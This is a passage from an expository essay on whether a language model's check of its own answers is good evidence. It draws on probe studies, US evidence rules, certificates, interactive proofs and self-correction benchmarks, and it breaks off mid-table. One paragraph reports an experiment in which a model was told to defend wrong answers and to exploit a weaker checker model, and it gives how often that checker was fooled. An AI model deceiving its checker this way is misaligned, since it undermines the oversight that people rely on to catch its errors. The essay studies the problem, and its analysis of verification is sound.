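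The researchers also recorded the activations at the line break straight after each answer, before the model had reached the request to check, so the request could not have influenced them. They then tested how well these activations predicted which wrong answers the model would go on to reject. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen rejected answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The activations scored 0.958, compared with 0.737 for the model's stated confidence and 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals. The probability the model had given to the words of its answer scored 0.481, no better than guessing.

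These activations also seem to help produce the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer inside the prompt, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the original activations at the line break brought back about three quarters of that ability.

This is good evidence that the model evaluates an answer in a partly different way from how it produces one. But the 0.958 measures how well the model's verdict can be predicted, and that verdict was wrong for 68% of the model's errors. Even a perfect score would only let us predict which errors the model would miss. When Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which changed answers would be right, the activations scored only 0.614, though the outward signals did no better than chance.

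Internal signals also mostly fail to separate one kind of error from the truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had two open models complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the wrong completions by how much they depended on the subject's name. A model might give Portland as an obscure person's birthplace for no particular reason, or Chicago as Barack Obama's because the two names often occur together. For a Llama model, existing detection methods caught errors of the first kind well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors of the second kind.

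Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, and that it recalls a false association in much the same way as a fact. The case for hidden information therefore depends on the assumption that whatever produced the error did not also produce the internal signs of a correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for wild guesses but much weaker for familiar misconceptions.

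### Slips and stable false beliefs

The remaining argument for self-checks is that models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one answer is a noisy sample of what the model would produce over many runs. If it gets a sum right on nine runs out of ten, the wrong answer on the tenth is a slip, and a second attempt will probably expose it. But if training has taught the model that Obama was born in Chicago, it may give that answer on every run. A falsehood that the model reliably produces is, loosely speaking, a stable false belief.

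Kalai's birthday fits neither description. The model gave a different date each time because it didn't know the right one. Asking again was useful because it showed that the model was guessing, but the model could not have learned the date from more attempts.

The generation-verification gap depends on this kind of variation, since filtering several answers to one question achieves nothing if they are all the same. Song and colleagues found that the smallest models gained nothing from checking their answers to mathematics problems, even when they solved some of the problems. To compare the other models, they divided each gain by the room left for improvement, so that going from 90% to 95% accuracy counts as a half. This relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training, at least when the model wrote out its reasoning before scoring an answer. The gap in percentage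 points did not grow steadily. A strong model has fewer errors to remove, and they tend to be subtler.

The growth has not carried over to newer models trained to reason at length before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that these models gain very little from a separate self-check, perhaps because they already check their work while solving and so remove most slips before giving an answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

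Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer, drew 15 more at random, and separated the errors that came out the same every time from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more.

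Repeated errors were also harder to detect than varying ones with every method tested. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answering science questions, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.76 on varying errors to 0.63 on repeated ones, and that of a probe fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A method that looks for disagreement between samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. So asking the model directly, as P(True) does, can still detect a few stable false beliefs that comparing samples misses. Checking an answer by a different method can do better still. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation can catch a sign error that the model makes every time it solves one.

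A self-check that mostly catches slips can become weaker evidence as models improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, 30 wrong through slips and 10 wrong because of stable false beliefs. Its self-check passes every right answer, catches 80% of the slips and misses all the false beliefs. So 16 of the 40 wrong answers pass, and a pass raises confidence in an answer from 60% to 79%. A better model gets 85 right, with 5 slips and the same 10 false beliefs. The same check now passes 11 of the 15 wrong answers, and a pass raises confidence only from 85% to 89%. The likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.4, even though the check still catches 80% of slips. A ratio measured on last year's model may therefore overstate how much evidence a pass from this year's model provides.

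## The case for evidence that others can test

Users can check some evidence without relying on any model's accuracy. Suppose a model claims that 391 is not prime and, when a user asks why, replies that 17 × 23 = 391. The factors come from the same source as the claim, so they would fail any test that requires a second source. But the user can multiply them herself, and the result proves the claim regardless of who suggested the factors.

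The middle position on self-checks builds on cases like this, and holds that a claimant's own support is good evidence to the extent that other people can test it or have tested the process behind it. Sometimes people can test only the process. Nobody can re-examine the breath a driver blew into a breathalyser last month, but a laboratory can show that the device gives correct readings on samples of known alcohol content. American courts have rules for both situations, most of which concern authentication.

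### What authentication proves

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. This standard is low. A witness who recognises the voices on a recording can usually meet it, even if the speakers were lying.

Rule 902 lists items that need no such witness, including newspapers and public documents with a seal and signature. According to the drafters' notes, the risk of forgery is very small for most of these items, and forging a sealed public document is a crime and fairly easy to detect. Although the items seem to be accepted as proof of their own authenticity, which would violate the strict position, a seal is good evidence because other people could expose a fake one, and the opposing party may still try to.

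*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposal to treat the sealed records of Native American tribes like those of other governments. The proposal came from Furman's committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. Prosecutors use these records to prove that a defendant or victim is Indian, which can be an element of a federal crime. Jami Johnson, a federal public defender and a citizen of the Choctaw Nation, objected. She said defence lawyers can now interview the tribal official who certifies a record, but a seal would end most inquiries because outsiders have little access to tribal records. The committee saw no reason to trust a tribe's seal less than a state's, and voted eight to one to put the proposal out for public comment. Its reasoning is a good answer to worries about forgery, but it doesn't help a defendant whose genuine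 record contains a mistake, because someone has to check the record's contents to find it.

Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify a copy of a hard drive by comparing its hash value with the original's. A hash value is a short code that a program calculates from all the data, so changing a single file would almost certainly change it. The opposing party can run the same calculation, so it doesn't have to take the certifier's word for the match.

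Some machine output can't be authenticated by a witness who recognizes what it shows. For example, no witness can testify that an X-ray looks like a patient's broken rib if nobody has seen the rib. Rule 901(b)(9) therefore lets a party authenticate the image with evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Accuracy is part of authenticity here, because the image is a picture of the patient's rib only if the machine depicts what is in front of it.

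The standard is still low, and Furman explains that a party can meet it without proving that the output is reliable. Investigators use software from Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, another federal defender, told the committee that a plain copy may need no expert, but that a court should demand more if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers relationships between people. An expert can check the copy against the phone but has nothing on the phone to check the inference against.

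### A judge questions Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a judge in Saratoga County, New York, dealt with this problem by questioning Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. A trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas, and a beneficiary claimed she should have sold it and invested the money. The beneficiary's expert calculated the loss and cross-checked his figures with Copilot. In court he couldn't remember what he had asked it, and he couldn't explain how it worked or which sources it had used.

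Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot himself by asking it, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. The replies were broadly positive but included a recommendation that experts verify anything important. Schopf took this as a sign that even Copilot's developers saw a need for human supervision. He held that lawyers must disclose evidence generated by AI and that, before admitting it, a court should hold a hearing on whether the method is generally accepted.

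The replies about reliability were the weakest part of his test. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time could give the same cautious advice as one that is wrong 40% of the time, so the advice barely helps to distinguish them. Running the sum on three computers was much more informative. The three figures differed by only about 0.3%, but the question has one right answer, so at least two of them were wrong. Matching figures would have been weaker evidence, because all three could have contained the same mistake. The best check was to work out the sum from the fund's published returns, which would have made Copilot unnecessary.

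### Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert witness's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But the rule concerns witnesses, so a party might avoid it by submitting an AI system's conclusion directly, or through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the system's output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposed releasing the new rule for public comment.

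Of the 59 written comments, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 asked for changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead and to require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

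Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, a judge should usually consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and showing that the process rarely errs. So the draft would allow evidence from an opaque system if outsiders had measured its errors on similar cases. For a self-check, that would mean measuring how often the model confirms its own false claims of the kind at issue.

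Some commenters suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert unnecessary. This could mean that a system certifies its own accuracy, which repeats Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. It could also mean that the system produces something a judge can test, in which case the judge doesn't need to trust the certification.

The committee's members disagreed about whether the rule was needed yet. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, said that the problem had not arisen and that the department would prefer no Rule 707. Owens replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The committee sent the revised draft to its autumn meeting instead of publishing it again, so any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

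Before that meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the other side can test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine, even if the evidence is reliable enough to admit. A validation study may establish that a system errs in 2% of cases, but a defendant wants to know whether it erred in his.

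The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images made with AI). Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she doesn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Another working draft, Rule 901(c), would respond by making authentication harder. If a challenger produced actual evidence that an item was fabricated, its proponent would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the people in a video would then no longer be enough, because those people would look the same in a good fake.

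Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight warning signs that could support a challenge. Brinsa points out that at least six, including missing metadata and gaps in the record of who held the file, concern the file's history or outside evidence rather than anything visible or audible in the recording. If nobody can tell a real recording from a fake by examining it, courts will have to rely more on records that others can check.

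Neither rule is in force. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### Certificates

A certificate supports a claim in a way that anyone can test by a fixed procedure, without trusting whoever supplied it. The factors of 391 are a small example. A much harder example came in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had solved an old puzzle about the codes that protect much of the internet.

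Several US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography use curves supplied by the National Security Agency. The agency derived each curve from a number called a seed, and anyone could run the published formula to confirm that the seed gave the curve. But it never explained where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. Running the formula could not rule this out, because it showed only that the curve came from the seed.

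An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. In 2023, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), an internal Claude model found the answer in under half an hour, and the recollection had misled the searchers. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

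He could do this because such a generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, so anyone with the right generator and starting time can check whether it produces the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 10⁴⁸ possible values. The chance that any of a billion guesses would match a given seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁹. Someone could fake an explanation by hiding the seed inside it, but a clock time is far too short to hide a 160-bit number.

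This evidence is almost conclusive, and it would be just as strong if a known liar had given the explanation. But it supports only the claim about where the seeds came from. We still have only Anthropic's word that Claude needed less than half an hour. The evidence also doesn't prove that the curves have no secret weakness, because the agency could have run the generator at many different times and kept the results it liked. A backdoor is now much less plausible, but that conclusion takes a further step of reasoning.

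Mathematicians can get certificates for much longer arguments by writing them in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof written by a model, the proof is valid even if no human has read it. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is the same for every proof, and anyone who doubts it can run the proof through a separately written checker.

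Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English claim. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A model could therefore give a valid proof that 3 − 5 = 0, and a reader who took the statement to be about ordinary subtraction would believe something false. Similar mismatches in a long theorem can be hard to spot. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean's definitions. If the only assurance that the statement matches the claim comes from the model that wrote them, the model is still checking its own work on that point.

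### Hidden challenges

A claimant can sometimes prove a claim by answering questions she couldn't have predicted, without handing over a certificate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the theory of these interactive proofs in the 1980s.

Suppose Anna tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He shows her one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Anna can always tell if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. The chance that she guesses correctly ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

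This game has the two properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that an honest claimant with a true claim is very likely to pass, and here she always does. Soundness means that a false claim is very unlikely to pass, whatever strategy the claimant uses. Anna is certain to give ten correct answers if her claim is true and has a 1/1,024 chance if it is false, so ten correct answers have a likelihood ratio of 1,024. Ben's confidence afterwards also depends on how likely he thought the claim was beforehand. If he gave it a 1% chance, ten correct answers would raise that to about 91%, not to 1,023/1,024.

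All ten answers come from Anna, but they can be much stronger evidence than ten confirmations from a model because of what Ben asks. If he asked ten times whether the balls were different colours, she could say yes every time without being able to tell. His coin flip makes the right answer unpredictable unless she can see a difference, and because he flips again each round, a lucky guess doesn't help her with the next one. The proof would fail if she could see the coin, or if he swapped the balls every other time and she noticed the pattern.

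*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, adapts this idea to a person questioning a model. The person decides what to check, the model supplies the details, and a single failed check rejects the claim. Unlike Ben, the person may make mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. Then the chance that a false claim passes is at most

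1 − c(1 − q)

In the colour game q is 1/2. If Ben does each check correctly at least 90% of the time, a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most 0.55, and all ten rounds with a probability of at most about 1/395. His mistakes can also make a true claim fail, so its guaranteed minimum chance of passing all ten rounds falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Adding rounds gives more protection against false claims but lowers this minimum further.

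These limits have to hold after any conversation and against any strategy the model might use. A person can't get them just by asking probing questions, because a model that is wrong may have a plausible reply to each. In the researchers' example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and one fails, each correct check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the organiser is right 90% of the time, she would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of false acceptance below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be better, because it takes 200 checks and would miss a single conflict about 1% of the time if her mistakes were independent.

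Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). A person can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. They choose a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by one matrix and then the other, and compare the result with the claimed product multiplied by the same column. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In the researchers' calculation, the chance of accepting a wrong product was at most 3.3% with five such tests, compared with 6.2% when multiplying the matrices by hand. These figures depend on assumptions about how error-prone people are at each task. When the researchers assumed that the full multiplication was half as taxing, the limit for multiplying by hand fell to 3.4%. No one has yet measured these figures with real people.

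The researchers also ran simulations in which one model defended its answers and another, the checker, questioned it. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the checker accepted the first model's initial answer without a change, and the resulting likelihood ratios.

| Answering model and checker | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
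|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |

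The Gemini pair made too few errors on GPQA Diamond for its ratio to mean much. In the Sonnet and Haiku pair, Haiku's acceptance was decent evidence on the easier test but useless on the harder one, perhaps because Haiku didn't know enough to ask questions that could expose a mistake.

In another experiment on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, or 9% when Sonnet was also told to exploit a weaker checker. It had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, though that figure comes from only 47 answers. A likely explanation is that Sonnet's honest mistakes were concentrated on hard questions, which Haiku also struggled with, while the deliberate ones covered easy questions too.

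None of these conversations was an interactive proof in the strict sense. No protocol set Haiku's questions or its standard for accepting a claim, so nothing limited the probability that it would accept a false one. The simulations measure how well one model can question another, but they lack the guarantees of an interactive proof, which apply only to reviews that use the prescribed checks.

### Claims without certificates

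Most claims that people bring to a chatbot have no certificate. No calculation can confirm who won a basketball game in 2013, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or whether a summary of a report is fair. Some of these claims can be supported by citing a source that others can read, but even a genuine source may be wrong. Many useful answers depend on judgement and can't be checked mechanically. If only certificates counted, the middle position would apply to almost no ordinary use.

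Defenders of self-checks can reply that testing the process also counts. A breathalyser reading is evidence because a laboratory has compared the device's other readings with known samples, and a self-check with a measured error rate is similar. For example, the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues gives GPT 5.4's "yes" to a similar question some weight as evidence, even though no one can inspect the model's memory.

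This reply works only if the tests resemble actual use. A measured rate is also an average, whereas the soundness of an interactive proof protects against each false claim separately. A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers overall might pass every wrong answer about a law that changed after its training, and the average would not protect a tenant who asks about that law.

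## Does a model's verdict on its own answer separate right from wrong?

Researchers first used self-verification to improve answers, and in 2023 and 2024 they disagreed about whether it did. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model answers a request, then repeatedly writes feedback on its answer and uses the feedback to revise it until a stopping condition is met. The method needs no extra training.

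Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some reported successes with self-correction depended on experimenters using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, telling the model to continue also told it to pick another option, so it could eventually get every question right by elimination.

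Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,221 common-sense questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when an answer key determined which answers it should change, but fell to 41.8% after two rounds of deciding for itself. On school mathematics problems, its score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key and fell to 74.7% without it. GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the same problems.

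In one writing task in *Self-Refine*, some of the gain came from the request for feedback, which explained more clearly than the original request what the text had to contain. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions in the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 100 puzzles of each of four kinds, all of which a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the ordinary words disguised. The table shows how many puzzles GPT-4 solved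 in one attempt, in up to 15 rounds of self-critique, and in up to 15 rounds with a program that only reported whether each attempt was right. The last two columns come from a larger set of proposed solutions that GPT-4 judged.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Checking program | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
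| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Most of the checking program's benefit came from ending the attempts once it accepted an answer. GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles when Stechly and colleagues gave it no feedback and simply repeated the same question, up to 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

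The last two columns give a mixed picture of self-verification, though these results are often taken to show that it is worthless. In the Game of 24, a pass from GPT-4 is strong evidence that the answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. It did little good because GPT-4 was right only 5% of the time to begin with, and a pass raises that to only about 29%. The drop from five solved puzzles to three is too small to mean much. In Blocksworld the ratio is about 4.6, and self-critique did help. In graph colouring it is about 0.65, so a pass was, if anything, a slight sign that the colouring was wrong.

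Whether revision helps depends on the quality of the next attempt as well as on the verdict. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters check and correct their own reasoning. On average, a check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and left 66.9% of right ones alone, so right answers were about 2.1 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. Yet the models changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

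Suppose such a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100. It will flag about 20 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, so 42% of the flagged answers are right. Replacing them all raises accuracy only if the model gets more than 42% of those questions right on the next attempt, and those questions are likely to be harder for the model.

Samanta and colleagues got a net improvement by making the models more reluctant to change an answer. They restored the original answer whenever the model flagged an error but couldn't find it, or ran out of attempts without judging any of them correct. They kept a correction only if the model later judged it correct. Of the corrections they kept, 6.4% turned a wrong answer right and 2.5% turned a right answer wrong.

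### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the verdict more directly and compares self-verification with checks by other models. The study covers 37 open models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that range from sudoku to graduate-level science. Each checker reasoned in writing before it gave a verdict. The main measure is called verifier gain:

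verifier gain = share of passed answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The first term is the checker's precision, and the second is the solver's accuracy. Song and colleagues used the same subtraction for models judging themselves, but here the solver and the checker can be different models.

The gain predicts the improvement from asking for new answers until the checker passes one. The researchers tried this with 144 pairs of models, and the predicted improvement matched the actual improvement more closely as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

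Self-verification produced the smallest gains. Verification by another model in the same family did slightly better, and verification by a model from a different family did best. More accurate solvers gained no more from self-verification than less accurate ones. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

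A likely reason is that related models reason alike. The researchers found that the more similar the wording of two models' solutions, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker passed. After the Qwen models were trained to reason, they solved many more problems and became better at checking models from other families, but they passed more of their own errors.

The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-verification. The researchers also suggest that this is because these models already check their work while solving, citing how often phrases such as "let me check" appear in their outputs. Such phrases don't prove that a useful check took place, and the study didn't test whether the gain returned when the models were prevented from checking while solving. But the explanation fits the rise in false acceptance, because any error left in a finished answer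 would already have passed one check by the same model and so would be more likely than other errors to pass a second.

A checker's pass can be strong evidence and still produce a small gain if the solver is already accurate, because there is little left to improve. A checker whose pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 gains 33 points when the solver is right 60% of the time, but only about 4 points when the solver is right 95% of the time. Anyone judging a verdict's worth should therefore look at the pass rates for right and wrong answers as well as the gain.

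### Which answers a model can check

Self-verification helped little on any of the nine benchmarks, but checks of all kinds worked better on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. They worked best on two sets of mathematics problems, sudoku, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Finding a 3SAT solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Checking an answer about chemistry or social science, however, requires much the same knowledge as answering the question.

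Matrix multiplication has a shortcut for checking, the test with a random column of zeros and ones, although the paper says it has none. The models presumably repeated the multiplication instead of using this test. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, a self-check can gain nothing if the model uses the wrong method.

GPT-4's graph colouring is a more extreme case. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection in turn, but GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct ones, often after inventing connections that were not in the network. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but disguises the words, and GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of correct plans there, compared with 15.5% in Blocksworld. The model could apparently check plans only when they were about familiar things. These results are from 2024, and newer models are much better at such puzzles, but a self-check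 still requires a method that differs from the one that produced the answer and that the model can carry out reliably.

### Medical images

Questions about images often fail the first of these requirements. If a model misreads an X-ray, it has to read the same X-ray again to check its answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models that can read images (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each) on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered a question about an image and then, in a new conversation, judged whether that answer was correct.

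The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and a little over 80% of their right ones, so they were only about 1.15 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If a model were right 40% of the time, its acceptance would raise confidence in an answer from 40% to about 43%.

Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, so general leniency doesn't fully explain why they accept their own. They gave every wrong answer from all six models to all six checkers without revealing its author, which produced 122,364 verdicts. Their analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. A checker that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept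 70% to 90% of its own.

Part of this effect is a general preference for the model's own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but that difference came from only three of the six models. A general preference still weakens a self-check, because accepting more of both right and wrong answers brings the ratio closer to 1.

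One precaution is to hide the model's first answer and ask the question again. Jin and colleagues tried this with answers they knew to be wrong. The model gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases, and by a separate count it gave the right answer only about 8% of the time. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from copying it, but the model can still misread the image in the same way.

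In another test, researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same set of questions. The models still accepted 70.4% of the right answers they had accepted before, and 66.4% of the wrong ones. Some of the new images may have shown the same condition, but if the verdicts had depended closely on the details that made an answer right, the swap should have produced a larger difference between right and wrong answers.

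### Testing one visible difference

The repair that Jin and colleagues propose, MirageCheck, looks for a single observation that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. Suppose a model says that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, and then accepts this answer. MirageCheck asks the same model the question again without showing it the first answer, and this time it says the right lung. The rest of the procedure has three steps:

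1. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as which side of the image has a blurred lower edge.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image and without being told which answer came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

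The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer. The second answer serves only to show what needs checking. It doesn't count as a vote against the first, because a vote would add little if both answers came from the same misreading.

MirageCheck reduced the rate at which models accepted their own wrong answers from about 71% to between 40% and 45%. The paper's tables differ on the improvement over the best rival method, with one showing a drop of 14.6 percentage points and another 19.4. But the models also rejected more than a third of their right answers, up from less than a fifth. By either table, they were still only about 1.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, up from about 1.15 times.

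This is a small but real improvement in the evidence. On one set of questions, Jin and colleagues cancelled as many acceptances at random as MirageCheck had, and the verdicts became slightly less accurate overall, whereas MirageCheck made them clearly more accurate. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. MirageCheck calls the model about nine times per answer, so they compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts on two of the question sets. The vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. On the expert-level questions of MedXpert-QA, however, MirageCheck mostly just made the models stricter, and the ratio for an acceptance was below 1.1.

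The weak verdicts did more damage when the models used them as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which a model answered, judged its answer, and saw the verdict and explanation before answering again. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. For 87.7% of the questions it first got wrong, the model accepted a wrong answer at least once. With MirageCheck in the loop, that figure was 42.7% and accuracy finished at 41.3%, so the repair prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement over the first answers.

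### Stronger models on mathematics

The medical results don't reliably show how often larger models accept their own wrong answers. Small models can struggle to use evidence even when they are given it. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, five models had to judge claims about whether a marked box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the top or bottom half. They were correct 57% of the time when told the one coordinate that settled the question, and 48% of the time when told nothing. Medical images are also unusually hard for small models, whose rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on a sample of questions about ordinary images.

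Stronger models did much better on a demanding mathematics test. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier error.

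GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong steps, was 86.5%. Its published scores imply that it was at least 4.4 times as likely to pass a right step as a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 97% of right steps and 56% of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.7. The older GPT-4.1 passed nearly everything, so its ratio was about 1.1, similar to that of the medical models. All these models judged the same steps, so the differences are not due to the task.

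These ratios mix each model's own solutions with the others'. When Pandit and colleagues separated them, Gemini was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the others'. This resembles the bias in the medical study, but Gemini's errors may simply have been subtler, since GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in anyone else's. The evidence that Gemini favored its own correct steps was clearer. It passed 92.9% of them, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's correct steps.

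On most problems, all three models judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would have been right only as often as its steps were correct, so these self-checks did add information.

Longer reasoning helped more than repeated verdicts. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from lowest to highest increased its score for balanced accuracy on right and wrong steps from 61 to 75. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

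Newer models have not removed the tendency to pass wrong work. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to judge 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, which various models had written and experts had marked. The results from July 2026 include these:

| Checker | Right proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
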